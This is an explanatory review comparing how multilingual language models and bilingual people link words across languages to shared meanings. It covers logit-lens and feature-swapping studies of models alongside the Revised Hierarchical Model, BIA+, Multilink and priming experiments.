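# Shared concepts across languages in multilingual language models and in bilingual people

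## What is being compared: words, concepts and model layers

English "flower", French "fleur" and Chinese "花" are translation equivalents, words of different languages with roughly the same meaning. A person who speaks French and Chinese can read "fleur" and say "花". A multilingual language model, a computer program that learns from text in several languages to predict how a text continues, can also produce this translation. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this task on Meta's Llama-2 family of models. The prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" alone, and the model produced "花". Using a decoding technique called the logit lens, the researchers could read off the English word "flower" partway through the computation, although the prompt contained no English.

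"Fleur" and "花" both mean "flower", but they share no written characters and almost no sounds, so a speaker or a model must connect them through something other than how they look. Researchers who study bilinguals have long asked whether two vocabularies share one store of meanings, and whether speakers reach those meanings from their second language by way of their first. Researchers who study models ask whether "fleur" and "花" produce internal states with a common part, and whether that part is biased towards English. How similar these questions are depends on what "word", "concept" and "shared" mean in each field.

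### Two vocabularies in one person

Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, call a person's stored knowledge of words the mental lexicon. It covers each word's form (its sound and spelling), its grammar, and its links to meaning. Form and meaning are separable even in one language, since someone with a word on the tip of the tongue knows its meaning but can't recall its form. Bilinguals routinely have two forms for the same meaning, or nearly the same. *Language Mediated Concept Activation in Bilingual Memory Facilitates Cognitive Flexibility* points out that translation equivalents share most but not all of their conceptual features. A word can also have additional meanings that its translation lacks. Chinese "花" means "flower", like French "fleur", but it is also the everyday verb for spending money. Whether two languages share a store of meanings is therefore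 partly a matter of degree.

L1 is the language a person learned first, and L2 is the one learned second. The dominant language is the one the person uses best or most, and it need not be L1. Birdsong (2018), in *Plasticity, Variability and Age in Second Language Acquisition and Bilingualism*, describes international adoptees and speakers of a minority language at home whose L2 became dominant, and notes that dominance comes in degrees and can shift more than once in a lifetime. Proficiency is how well someone commands a language, while dominance compares two languages, so a "balanced" bilingual may be equally weak in both. Fluency and use can also point to different dominant languages in the same person, as with Birdsong's example of a parent who speaks more fluently in L1 but uses only L2 with the children. Hamann, Rinke and Genevska-Hanke (2019), in *Bilingual Language Development*, consider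 the definition of dominance far from settled.

The difference between an L1 and a dominant language matters for the comparison because many experiments with bilinguals compare a strong L1 with a weak L2, so order of learning and amount of use vary together. The two are easier to separate in a model. English made up 89.70% of Llama-2's training text, compared with 0.17% for German and 0.13% for Chinese, so English is its dominant language. English would count as its L1 only if the model had been trained on English before the other languages.

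Researchers can't observe a bilingual person's lexicon directly, so they time people's responses instead. The reasoning goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Franciscus Donders, who proposed that when a mental step is added to a task, the extra response time estimates the duration of that step. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015) critique the method's limits in *Donders is dead*, but still call the idea a central tenet of cognitive neuroscience. The method works only if the added step is the only relevant difference between the two tasks.

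A recent experiment shows how researchers infer shared concepts from response times. In *Within- and cross-language repetition priming in verb generation*, Wang, Fan and Tian (2026) showed Chinese students with modest English an English noun and asked for the first English verb that came to mind. The students had seen some of the nouns a few minutes earlier in English, others only in Chinese translation, and others not at all. They took 2,698 milliseconds on average for new nouns. They took 2,234 if they had earlier judged the Chinese equivalent for its meaning, which was 464 milliseconds faster. If they had only checked whether a written component belonged to the Chinese word, they were 128 milliseconds faster, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. So something carried over from Chinese to English, but reliably only when the students had attended to meaning.

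Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two languages largely share verb concepts, but their results don't require that conclusion. A student who silently translated the Chinese noun into English during the earlier task would also have been faster later, even without a shared concept. Two seconds is long enough to do this. *The time-course of single-word reading* reports that deciding whether a string of letters is a word takes about 600 milliseconds or more on average.

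### Tokens, layers and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama-2). How often a word is a single token varies by language. In the word lists that Wendler and colleagues used, 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian words were single tokens. All of the Chinese words were, because the researchers had chosen only single-token words for that language.

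The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it has learned for that token: 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2, 8,192 in the largest. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The vector at one position in the text after a given layer is a latent. Each layer computes an adjustment from the latents at that position and all earlier positions, and adds it to what is already there. For position *i* and layer *j*,

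$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where *h* is the latent and *f* the layer's computation. Since layers add to the latent and never change its length, latents from early and late layers are the same kind of object, and one can ask of any of them what it contains.

After the last layer the model has to turn the latent at the final position into a prediction. It multiplies that latent by the unembedding matrix *U*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a score *z* for each token *t*, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

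$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

With the "fleur" prompt, the row for "花" should end up with the highest score.

A language model has no exact equivalent of an entry in a mental lexicon. The closest thing to a word's form is a token with its input vector and its row of *U*, but no part of the model is assigned to meaning. If a model has anything like a concept of a flower, researchers have to look for it in the latents between input and output and decide what would count as finding it.

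During training, a model is given running text, predicts the next token, and has its parameters (internal numbers) adjusted according to the error. Nothing in this standard procedure labels "fleur" and "花" as equivalents. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages, with half of the text in English and no translation exercises or deliberately added translations. At first the model mostly copied. When asked for the French equivalent of German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), it produced "irréparable", which keeps the opening letters but loses the meaning. It began to translate words that had no token in common with their equivalents only after about 11 billion tokens of text. By the end of training, it translated 32.1% of the test words correctly.

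However, web text contains some translations by accident, such as bilingual theses, dictionary sites and holiday rentals described in two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that about 2% of the documents in their web text mixed languages, and trained models with and without them. Without them, the average translation score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Removing the mixed-language documents changed scores on understanding and reasoning tasks by no more than 4%, and lowered scores on answering questions across languages by about 10%.

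Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, took the opposite approach and deliberately added translated sentences, which made up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the text for four English-Finnish models. After 200 billion tokens, the internal states for the two languages matched about equally well in all four. Chance translations therefore seem to help a model translate a great deal but add little to what the languages share inside it. The evidence does not quite extend to zero exposure, because Shao and colleagues identified languages sentence by sentence and could have missed a stray French word in an English page.

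### What "shared" can mean

Researchers who report that two languages share a representation may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the same units are active in both languages, that the two languages' representations have a similar geometry, or that the same units causally affect behavior in both.

To compare activity, researchers record which units respond in each language. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) examines whether the neurons (single units inside a model's layers) that pick out the idea of a dwelling in English "house" also do so for Spanish "casa" and German "Haus". A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units active in both languages divided by the number active in either. If each language activates 128 units and 64 of them are shared, the index is 64/192, or one third. The index is easy to over-interpret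 because it also counts shared units that respond to digits, proper names or quotation marks, which are not evidence of a common idea of a house.

Geometry is how representations are arranged relative to one another. Suppose the English representation of "flower" lies close to that of "tree" and far from that of "invoice", and the French representations are arranged the same way. The two geometries then match, even if different units carry them. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, 2025) reports such a match between separate models trained on entirely different languages, most strongly in their middle layers. Because separate models have no units in common, similar geometry alone cannot show that one system uses the same parts for both languages.

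The angle between latents can also be misleading. Leino and Tiedemann found that latents for English sentences and their Finnish translations were close together in the middle layers, but so were latents for unrelated sentences, because all the model's latents lay in a small region. Even in an untrained model, translations were closer together than random pairs, perhaps because names look alike in both languages. A measure of correlation between the two sets of latents, which ignores linear differences between them, gave firmer evidence. It peaked at about 0.7, well above its values for the untrained model and for shuffled sentence pairs.

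Neither kind of measurement shows that a model uses what it shares. Testing that requires replacing part of the activity from one language with activity from another and checking whether this preserves the output. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) applied all three tests to five small models, using school mathematics problems that each model had solved correctly in six languages. It broke the latents down into features, units that each ideally respond to one recognisable property of the text. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, 87 to 96% of the active features coincided between languages, compared with 4 to 6% in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, although the Llama model had also solved its problems in all six languages.

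Bogdanov and Huang then trained a second decomposition that pulled together the features for the same problem in different languages. The geometry became more similar at nearly every layer of every model. But when they swapped the values of the common features between languages, the disruption per swapped feature grew at all 16 Gemma layers they tested, and shrank at only 7 of 17 in Llama. They write that the three levels "need not agree". They tested only small models on a single type of task, but one such case is enough to show that similar geometry doesn't guarantee interchangeable features.

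In people, brain scans provide evidence about activity and geometry, though even the smallest spot a scanner can resolve contains a great many neurons. Reaction-time experiments are closer to the causal test, since the experimenter changes what a person has just read and the response changes as a result, but they cannot identify which internal unit carried the effect. The strongest evidence available for models has no direct human counterpart, because no experimenter can copy the state that "fleur" produces in a person's brain into the moment of reading "花", which is roughly what Bogdanov and Huang did with a model.

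### Concepts with and without a world

Even better instruments would not remove a further limit to the comparison, which is that people's concepts come partly from perception and action. A person's concept of a flower, for example, comes partly from seeing, smelling and picking flowers. According to Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, theorists increasingly recognize that concepts draw on sensory and motor experience as well as on language. People can report these ties in some detail. For the Lancaster norms, described in *Words that make SENSE* (2026), 3,500 participants rated 39,707 English words on six kinds of perception and five parts of the body used in action.

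None of this is available to a model trained only on text. Körner and colleagues use "concept" for an abstract idea that different words can express, which is sensible for building a vocabulary test. Inside such a model, "concept" refers only to whatever the internal states for "flower", "fleur" and "花" have in common.

Researchers disagree about how much is missing. *Language writ large* holds that models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that connects people's words to things in the world. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, replies that it is premature to rule models out as accounts of human language for this reason, and that the answer depends on what their internal representations are like. Text does seem to carry some of the structure of the perceived world. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) cites work in which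 a simple linear mapping took the representations of text-only models onto those of models trained on images with captions. This is again a finding about geometry, and the representations could match in this way without the text-only models having any sensory experience of the world.

A bilingual person can connect "fleur" and "花" because both words apply to something the person has seen. A model trained only on text has to connect them through the contexts in which they appear in writing. Both could therefore have a single store of meanings for the two languages, but the stores could differ in what they contain and in how the languages came to share them.

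## Theories of how bilinguals link two vocabularies to meaning

In *Languages in Contact* (1953), the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways in which a bilingual might connect words to their meanings. In a coordinate arrangement, an English speaker who has learned French has separate concepts for "flower" and "fleur". In a compound arrangement, both words connect to a single concept. In a subordinate arrangement, "fleur" connects only to the word "flower", so the speaker reaches its meaning through the English word.

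Reading "fleur" should affect how easily a person then understands "flower" differently under each of these arrangements. A compound bilingual should understand "flower" faster after reading "fleur", having just used the same concept. A coordinate bilingual should gain much less. In a subordinate bilingual, the effect should depend on direction, since "fleur" always brings up "flower" but the speaker can understand "flower" without French. In 1954 Susan Ervin and Charles Osgood reworked Weinreich's distinction and put more weight on the setting in which a person learned each language. Someone who spoke French only at home and English only at school should be more likely to form separate concepts than someone who learned French from a list of English translations.

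### Word association and concept mediation

In 1984 Mary Potter and colleagues set out two hypotheses that response times could distinguish. Under word association, second-language words link to first-language words, much as in Weinreich's subordinate arrangement. Under concept mediation, the words of both languages link directly to shared concepts and not to each other, as in the compound arrangement.

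The hypotheses make different predictions about two tasks that both end with the speaker saying "fleur". In one, the speaker translates the written word "flower". In the other, the speaker names a picture of a flower in French. A picture contains no word, so naming it has to begin with the concept. Under word association the routes are

- translation: "flower" → "fleur"
- picture naming: picture → concept → "flower" → "fleur"

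and picture naming, with its additional steps, should take longer. Under concept mediation, both tasks pass through the concept and go straight from there to "fleur", so they should take about the same time. As Donders's method requires, a fair comparison has to allow for any difference in the time it takes to recognise a picture and to read a word.

Both hypotheses could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. *How Mandarin–English bilinguals interpret qián/forward* attributes word association to beginners and concept mediation to intermediate learners, but notes that there may be no sharp boundary between proficiency levels.

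### The Revised Hierarchical Model

Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart combined the two routes in 1994. Their Revised Hierarchical Model has one store of L1 words, another of L2 words, and a single one of concepts. Every store connects to the other two, but the links differ in strength, and some change as the person learns.

An English-speaking adult who starts learning French already has strong links between English words and concepts, but weak links or none between French words and concepts. *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* describes the model as starting with very weak French links, while *Bilinguals implicitly name objects in both their languages* describes it as starting with none. With a very weak link, a beginner could get some of the meaning of "fleur" directly, whereas with no link, the beginner would have to go through "flower" every time.

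The links between the two word stores are also unequal. *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory* traces this to the way people study. Learners attach each new L2 word to its L1 translation, which builds a strong link from "fleur" to "flower". They get less practice retrieving "fleur" from "flower", so that link stays weaker.

Because of these strengths, the model makes its best-known prediction, that learners translate faster from L2 to L1 than from L1 to L2. A learner who sees "fleur" follows the strong word link to "flower" and says it, without needing the concept. In the other direction, "flower" activates its concept strongly, but its word link to "fleur" is weak, so the learner goes from the English word to the concept and then along another weak link to the French word. Translation into L1 should therefore also depend less on meaning. If an experimenter groups the words by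 category, so that "rose", "tulip" and "daisy" follow one another, similar concepts become active together and can interfere with one another. That should disturb translation into L2 but have little effect on translation into L1.

As proficiency grows, the direct links between L2 words and concepts strengthen and the learner relies less on L1. *Lexical pathway from L2 to L1 activation in intermediate proficient bilinguals* describes the link from L2 words to L1 words as almost disappearing at very high proficiency. Translation in both directions would then have to pass through concepts, so the difference in speed between the two directions should shrink.

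The model uses the labels L1 and L2 for both the order in which a person learned the languages and their relative strength. A person whose L2 has become dominant may well have stronger links to concepts from L2 words than from L1 words, and Roberto Heredia argued in 1997 for basing hierarchical models on which language is dominant. Kroll and Stewart also did not quantify the strength of the links, so the model predicts which direction of translation should be faster, but not by how much.

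### Meanings that overlap in part

A single concept store works well if "flower" and "fleur" mean the same thing, but many translations match only loosely. *Changing views on word recognition in bilinguals* gives the example of "web", a word in both English and Dutch that English speakers use in many more contexts. The distributed feature model, which Annette de Groot developed in the early 1990s, allows for loose matches by breaking each meaning into features. A word and its translation each activate a set of features, and the two sets overlap to varying degrees.

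Concrete words should overlap in meaning across languages more than abstract words do. French and English speakers come across the same kinds of flower, so their words for flowers acquire similar features. Nobody can point at justice or poverty, so people learn what such words mean largely from how others use them, and that use can vary from one language to another.

The overlap between two words' features could affect how quickly bilinguals translate them. Suppose "flower" and "fleur" each have ten features and share nine. Reading "fleur" then supports "flower" with nine features, and no other English word has nearly as much support. Now suppose that an abstract French word shares only five of its ten features with its usual English translation, and four with another English word. The usual translation then has less support than "flower" did, and only slightly more than the other word, so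 choosing it should take longer. The model therefore predicts, as *Relations Between L2 Proficiency and L1 Lexical Property Evaluations* notes, that bilinguals translate concrete words faster than abstract ones.

A related proposal, the sense model, divides a word's meaning into senses, some shared with its translation and some specific to one language. The model fits Chinese "花", which can mean "spend" as well as "flower", while French "fleur" cannot. *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* argues that the sense model fixes two problems with the Revised Hierarchical Model. First, translations often differ in meaning. Second, if concepts were fully shared, each language should influence the other equally, but the Revised Hierarchical Model predicts that L1 influences L2 more strongly. The second objection is weak because the inequality in that model comes from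 the links, not the concepts. If "fleur" is only weakly linked to a shared concept, it will have little effect on "flower" even though the two words mean exactly the same thing.

### BIA+

The models described so far begin with a word the person has already recognised. But to recognise a written word, a bilingual has to match its letters against the words of two languages. Those words could be stored in one lexicon or two, and the letters could activate words in both languages or only in the one being read. *Changing views on word recognition in bilinguals* points out that these are separate questions, since a person could have two lexicons and still activate both at once.

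Dijkstra and van Heuven's *The architecture of the bilingual word recognition system* (2002) proposed a single lexicon in which letters activate words regardless of language. Their model, BIA+, extends their earlier Bilingual Interactive Activation model, a computer simulation that dealt only with spelling.

Recognition in BIA+ starts with the shapes of the letters. Each letter activates words in either language that have it in the same position and inhibits the rest. The active words then inhibit one another. When a Dutch speaker reads the English word "room", Dutch "rood" ("red") competes with it just as English "roof" does. Active written forms also activate their sounds and meanings, which can send activation back. Words can compete through spelling only if they share a script, so the spelling of French "fleur" should not activate Chinese words, though words that sound alike could still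 affect each other.

In BIA+, each word has a resting level of activation that depends on how often and how recently the person has met it. Most people have met their L2 words less often, so these words, along with their sounds and meanings, become active more slowly. Dijkstra and van Heuven conclude from this delay that L1 should generally affect L2 more than L2 affects L1. They also conclude that if a task allows answers from L1 spelling alone, people may respond before L2 has had time to affect them, so an experiment that finds no influence from L2 does not show that L2 was inactive. BIA+ thus also predicts an imbalance between the languages, but it can explain this with only a difference in speed, whereas Kroll and Stewart proposed a different route for L2 words.

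Readers also know which language a word belongs to. BIA+ represents this knowledge with one node for each language, which receives activation from all the words of that language. In the earlier model, an active Dutch node also inhibited every English word and vice versa. Dijkstra and van Heuven largely removed this influence because experiments suggested that readers work out a word's language too late for it to help them identify the word. They also suggest that the effect could be so small because each node connects to thousands of words. If a node had to divide a fixed amount of activation among ten thousand words, each would receive very little.

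A separate task and decision system monitors activity in the lexicon and produces a response. Dijkstra and van Heuven took the idea for this system from David Green's Inhibitory Control Model, a theory of how bilinguals manage their two languages. The instructions a person receives and the person's expectations can change how this system makes decisions, but not how active the words are. The grammar and meaning of the surrounding sentence can affect that activity.

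This division explains how the same lexicon can produce different results in different experiments. "Room" is an interlingual homograph, a word spelled the same in two languages but with different meanings. In Dutch it means "cream". BIA+ gives it two entries, each with its own resting level. Suppose a Dutch speaker has to press "yes" for English words and "no" for anything else. If the list contains no purely Dutch words, the Dutch entry is active but has no strong connection to either answer, so the person can respond to "room" as quickly as to an ordinary English word. Once the list includes Dutch words that require a "no", the Dutch entry becomes linked to "no" and the response to "room" slows down, even though the activity in the lexicon has not changed.

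Dijkstra and van Heuven consider this simpler and easier to test than a theory in which both the lexicon and the decisions can change. But they described the task and decision system only in words, as they did the components for sound and meaning. Unless the decision rules are fixed in advance, a researcher can explain a surprising difference between two experiments by changing them afterwards.

The language nodes remain controversial. *Top-down language-to-word inhibition effects in bilingual speakers* (van de Gevel, 2020) reviews brain recordings that suggest readers can detect a word's language before they identify the word. It also reviews an experiment in which French and British flags sped up responses to words of the matching language. Dijkstra and van Heuven replied that a flag might bring France to mind without activating the label on French words. In simulations, van de Gevel found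 no significant evidence that language nodes inhibit words, which agrees with BIA+. But the simulations used a model from Dijkstra's own group, and a nonsignificant result is not strong evidence that there is no effect.

### Multilink

By 2010 the two best-known models were in direct conflict. In *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) recommended replacing Kroll and Stewart's Revised Hierarchical Model with connectionist models such as BIA+, which are networks of simple linked units, because they better explained evidence that both languages are active during reading. In *The Revised Hierarchical Model*, Kroll, van Hell and colleagues (2010) accepted that the model needed revision, but replied that it was mainly about how new words become connected to meaning and how a person's learning history affects this, which a model of word recognition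 cannot explain alone. In a further reply, *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010) counted citations and found that researchers had used the Revised Hierarchical Model as often to study recognition as to study production.

The citation count shows that recognition experiments are a fair test of how researchers use the model, but BIA+ still has the gap that Kroll and colleagues identified. It explains how a Dutch speaker recognises "room", but not how that speaker goes on to say "kamer", its Dutch translation. *Multilink* (Dijkstra, Wahl and colleagues, 2018) combines assumptions from both models in a computer simulation of recognition and production. Each word has units for its written form, sound and meaning, and is connected to a language node. To translate "room", the network activates the written form, then the meaning, then the spoken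 forms connected to that meaning in both languages. The task and decision system selects the Dutch one. The simulated response times correlated more closely with human data than those of BIA+.

Multilink has no direct links between translation equivalents, although such links are central to the Revised Hierarchical Model. In *Multilink*, a thesis on an early version of the network, Lormans (2012) concluded that the translation data do not require them. The simulations used 4,017 English and 2,180 Dutch words and covered translation in both directions by people with high and low L2 proficiency. This result removes one reason for believing in word-to-word links, but it does not show that people lack them, since a network with such links might fit the data equally well.

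Multilink's treatment of inhibition between words also changed. A commentary, *Multilink for bilingual language production* (2018), listed the absence of such inhibition among the model's notable features, but *Optimizing word retrieval in Multilink across stimulus types and tasks* (2020) describes a second version that includes it. Another commentary, *The need for a universal computational model of bilingual word recognition* (2018), called Multilink promising but argued that such a model must be universal. The simulations used Dutch and English, which are closely related and share an alphabet.

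### One English word in three models

The differences are easiest to see with a single word, such as "room" when a native Dutch speaker reads it in an English sentence about a house.

In the Revised Hierarchical Model, when a Dutch speaker reads the English word "room", it activates its entry in the English word store. For a beginner, the strong link to the Dutch store then activates "kamer", which activates the concept. For a proficient reader, "room" activates the concept directly. Neither route involves the Dutch word "room", which means "cream", because the links between the stores connect translations, not words that look alike.

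The distributed feature model describes which features of meaning a word activates once a reader has recognized it. Some features of the English word "room", such as having walls and a door, also belong to the Dutch word "kamer". Others do not, because "room" can also mean space, as in having room for one more in a car, where a Dutch speaker would more naturally say "plaats" or "ruimte". Reading "room" therefore activates "kamer" strongly but not completely, and also activates other Dutch words to some extent.

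In BIA+, the letters activate both the English and Dutch entries for "room", along with similar words such as "roof" and "rood". The entry for the word this reader has met more often gains activation faster. The meanings "part of a house" and "cream" can both start to become active, but the sentence favors the first. Once the English entry becomes the most active, its language node identifies the word as English. The task and decision system then uses the meaning, pronunciation or language, depending on what the reader needs.

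The Revised Hierarchical Model and BIA+ are partly compatible. A Dutch beginner reading the English word "room" could activate "cream", because Dutch "room" has the same spelling, and also need the Dutch translation "kamer" to understand the word. The models differ on what improves with practice. In the Revised Hierarchical Model, the reader gains a more direct route to meaning, while in BIA+ the route stays the same and the English entry becomes active sooner.

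### From theories of people to tests of models

These theories don't apply directly to language models, which have no separate stores for words and concepts, but each theory can suggest a pattern to look for. The table covers a model that is given French text and whose dominant language is English, which stands in for L1.

| Theory | What to look for inside the model |
|---|---|
| Coordinate arrangement | "Fleur" and "flower" produce separate internal states, and changing one has little effect on the other. |
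| Word association (subordinate) | "Fleur" first produces a state specific to the English word "flower". Blocking that state also blocks the meaning. |
| Concept mediation (compound) | "Fleur" and "flower" lead to the same state without an English word in between. |
| Revised Hierarchical Model | The English step is strong early in training and fades with more French text. Translation into English depends less on meaning than translation into French. |
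| Distributed feature model | Translation equivalents share some features and not others, with more overlap for concrete words than for abstract ones. |
| BIA+ | Words of both languages become active together, frequent ones more easily. The required output language affects the final choice more than the initial candidates. |
| Multilink | Translation runs through states that carry meaning, and still works after a researcher removes any direct path between the two words. |

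## Translation and priming experiments with bilinguals

In the 1994 paper that introduced the Revised Hierarchical Model, Kroll and Stewart tested it on fluent Dutch-English bilinguals, who translated written words aloud in both directions. Some lists grouped the words by category, such as fruit, while others mixed the categories. The bilinguals translated faster from English, their second language, into Dutch than in the other direction. Grouping the words by category slowed translation into English but had no reliable effect on translation into Dutch.

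Grouping by category also slows picture naming, which requires the concept. Kroll and Stewart therefore took the fact that grouping slowed translation into English as a sign that this translation passed through concepts. Grouping did not slow translation into Dutch, so they concluded that it relied mainly on direct links between words. This second conclusion is less secure because it rests on finding no effect, and translation into Dutch was faster, which may have left less time for interference to build up.

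It is also hard to tell how good the participants' English was. Kawai, Niioka and colleagues (2026), in *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation*, note that the original paper described them as bilinguals but "not balanced bilinguals", and that the participants rated their own English on a ten-point scale. Without a common measure of proficiency, researchers who find no difference between translation directions can always suppose that their participants were too advanced to show one.

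### Priming between translation equivalents

Masked priming tests bilinguals without their knowing that translation is involved, unlike tasks in which they translate aloud. A row of symbols appears on a screen, followed by a word (the prime) for perhaps 50 milliseconds and then a string of letters. The person decides as quickly as possible whether the letters form a real word. The prime disappears too soon for the person to report it, but a Chinese-English bilingual still recognizes "flower" as a word faster after "花", its Chinese translation, than after an unrelated Chinese word.

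In *Chinese translation norms for 1,429 English words*, Wen and van Heuven (2016) cite experiments that found this effect in Hebrew-English, Japanese-English and Chinese-English bilinguals. The languages in each pair use different scripts, so visual resemblance cannot explain the effect. Deliberate translation cannot explain it either, although it was a possible explanation for the verb experiment by Wang and colleagues.

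The effect is usually larger when the prime is in L1 and the target in L2. In the opposite direction it is often small, and some experiments do not find it at all. This is hard to reconcile with the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which the strongest link between words runs from L2 to L1. If priming travelled along that link, "flower" should prime "花" more than "花" primes "flower". One possible defence of the model is that priming travels through concepts instead, which L1 words activate more strongly, but then the word links contribute little to the effect.

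BIA+ offers a simpler explanation. L2 words become active more slowly in that model, so a briefly shown L2 prime may not activate much before the L1 target appears. The L1 target is also easy to recognise without a prime.

### When the other language gets in the way

Cognates are words similar in form and meaning in two languages, such as English "guitar" and Spanish "guitarra". Bilinguals often name a picture faster when its names in their two languages are cognates. The usual explanation is that the picture activates both names, and their shared sounds reinforce each other. Costa, Pannunzi and colleagues (2016) offer another explanation in *Do bilinguals automatically activate their native language*. Cognates are easier to learn, so a Spanish speaker may know "guitar" better than other English words, and would name the picture quickly even if Spanish were inactive.

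Learning is a less plausible explanation when the advantage appears in the first language. Van Assche, Duyck and colleagues reported in 2009 that Dutch-English bilinguals reading Dutch sentences spent less time on cognates such as "schip" ("ship") than on other Dutch words. These readers knew the Dutch words before they learned any English. The result does not rule out learning, because years of reading "ship" might still have strengthened "schip".

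Interlingual homographs such as "room" give better evidence that both languages are active. In the experiments behind Dijkstra and van Heuven's account of these words, Dutch-English bilinguals were much slower to accept homographs as English words, but only when the list included purely Dutch words. When asked to accept words of either language, they accepted homographs faster than ordinary English words. An active Dutch reading can explain both results, because it conflicts with the right answer in the first task and supports it in the second. How well someone has learned a word can't explain why they respond to it slowly in one task and quickly in the other.

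However, both of these tasks presented Dutch words, which could have activated Dutch. Spivey and Marian (1999), in *Cross Talk Between Native and Second Languages*, avoided this by keeping the session in one language and tracking eye movements. When late bilinguals were told to pick up an object, they glanced more often at another object if its name in the unused language began with sounds similar to those of the word they heard. In a later version that Costa and colleagues describe, Russian-English bilinguals heard "pick up the shark" and tended to look at a balloon, which is "sharik" in Russian.

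These glances happen because a word the person hears sounds like a word in the other language. They show that sounds activate words in both languages, as letters do in BIA+, but not that a bilingual who hears "shark" also activates the Russian word for a shark. To test that, an experimenter has to detect whether a translation is active when the person neither hears nor says it.

### Hidden Chinese in English word pairs

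Thierry and Wu (2007), in *Brain potentials reveal unconscious translation during foreign-language comprehension*, tested for unconscious translation using only English words. Chinese-English bilinguals who had learned English late read or heard pairs of words, one after the other, and judged whether their meanings were related. Half of the pairs had Chinese translations that shared a character. For example, "train" and "ham" are unrelated in meaning and look and sound nothing alike, but their Chinese translations, "huo che" (火车) and "huo tui" (火腿), both begin with the character for "fire".

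Some word pairs were related in meaning, some contained the hidden repetition, some had both properties and some had neither, so the researchers could separate the effect of the repetition from that of meaning. "Wood" and "carpenter", for example, are related in meaning, and their translations ("mu tou" and "mu jiang") share a character. While the bilinguals made their judgements, electrodes on the scalp recorded the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is smaller when earlier material has made the word easier to process.

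The bilinguals did not notice the repetitions, which had no detectable effect on their response times or accuracy. But the N400 was smaller when the Chinese translations shared a character, whether or not the English words were related. In *Found in translation*, Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry (2018) put this effect at about 1 microvolt, compared with about 2 for relatedness in meaning. The repetition also had an effect in Chinese speakers who read the translations in Chinese, but not in English speakers who knew no Chinese. Thierry and Wu concluded that the bilinguals had automatically and unconsciously activated the Chinese translations.

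Costa and colleagues describe a later experiment by Wu and Thierry in which a repeated sound in the Chinese translations reduced the N400 but a repeated spelling did not. This suggests that the bilinguals activated the sounds of the Chinese words. In another later experiment, deaf people who knew American Sign Language and English were faster to judge that English words were related when the signs for those words had similar forms.

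Hidden repetition can also affect response times. *Electrophysiological correlates of masked orthographic and phonological priming in Chinese–English bilinguals* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which Chinese-English bilinguals decided whether strings such as "thing" were English words. They were faster when the masked prime was "east", because the Chinese translations of "east" (东) and "thing" (东西) share a character. *Electrophysiological dynamics of Chinese phonology during visual word recognition in Chinese-English bilinguals* reports that hidden repetition also sped up responses in a relatedness task much like Thierry and Wu's, and suggests that earlier experiments may have missed the effect because they had fewer trials with a repetition.

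The finding has not held for every pair of languages. *Testing for Nonselective Bilingual Lexical Access Using L1 Attrited Bilinguals* looked for it in Spanish-English bilinguals, including some whose Spanish had weakened through disuse. Those who had kept most of their Spanish showed a reduced N400, as expected, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers point to differences in script and design, including that Thierry and Wu's Chinese translations repeated whole characters, while the Spanish translations were only related. A hidden repetition may therefore need to be quite conspicuous in L1 to have a measurable effect in L2.

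### Live translation or learned links

Costa and colleagues accept Thierry and Wu's result but not the conclusion that the bilinguals activated Chinese during the experiment. They argue that a Chinese speaker who is learning English activates Chinese words along with the new English ones. When the learner encounters "train", it activates its Chinese translation "huo che", which activates the similar-sounding "huo tui", which activates its English translation "ham". Words that are active together tend to become linked, so "train" and "ham" become directly linked within English. Years later, "train" could make "ham" easier to process even if no Chinese word became active.

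They built a small simulation to show that this could work. It has six words: "train", "ham", "apple" and their Chinese translations. At the start the only link is between "huo che" and "huo tui". On each training trial the simulation gives one English word a strong input and its translation a weaker one, lets the activity spread, and then strengthens links. In the form that Oppenheim and colleagues give, using the original code, a link from word *j* to word *i* changes only if *i* is active above a threshold $\Theta$, and then by

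$$\Delta w_{ij} = x\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_j-\Theta}{\beta}\right)(1-w_{ij})\,\frac{2}{1+e^{\tau/\Omega}}$$

Here *w* is the strength of the link, *a* is a word's activity, *x* is a random number between 0 and 0.001, and $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as *j* becomes more active, at a rate set by $\beta$. The last factor shrinks as the number of training trials $\tau$ grows, at a rate set by $\Omega$, so learning slows down. No factor is negative, so links can strengthen but never weaken.

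In Costa and colleagues' simulation, presenting "train" activated "ham" more than "apple" after 30,000 trials. The difference was almost the same after they disconnected Chinese. They called the simulation a proof of concept and did not claim it showed that bilinguals leave Chinese inactive.

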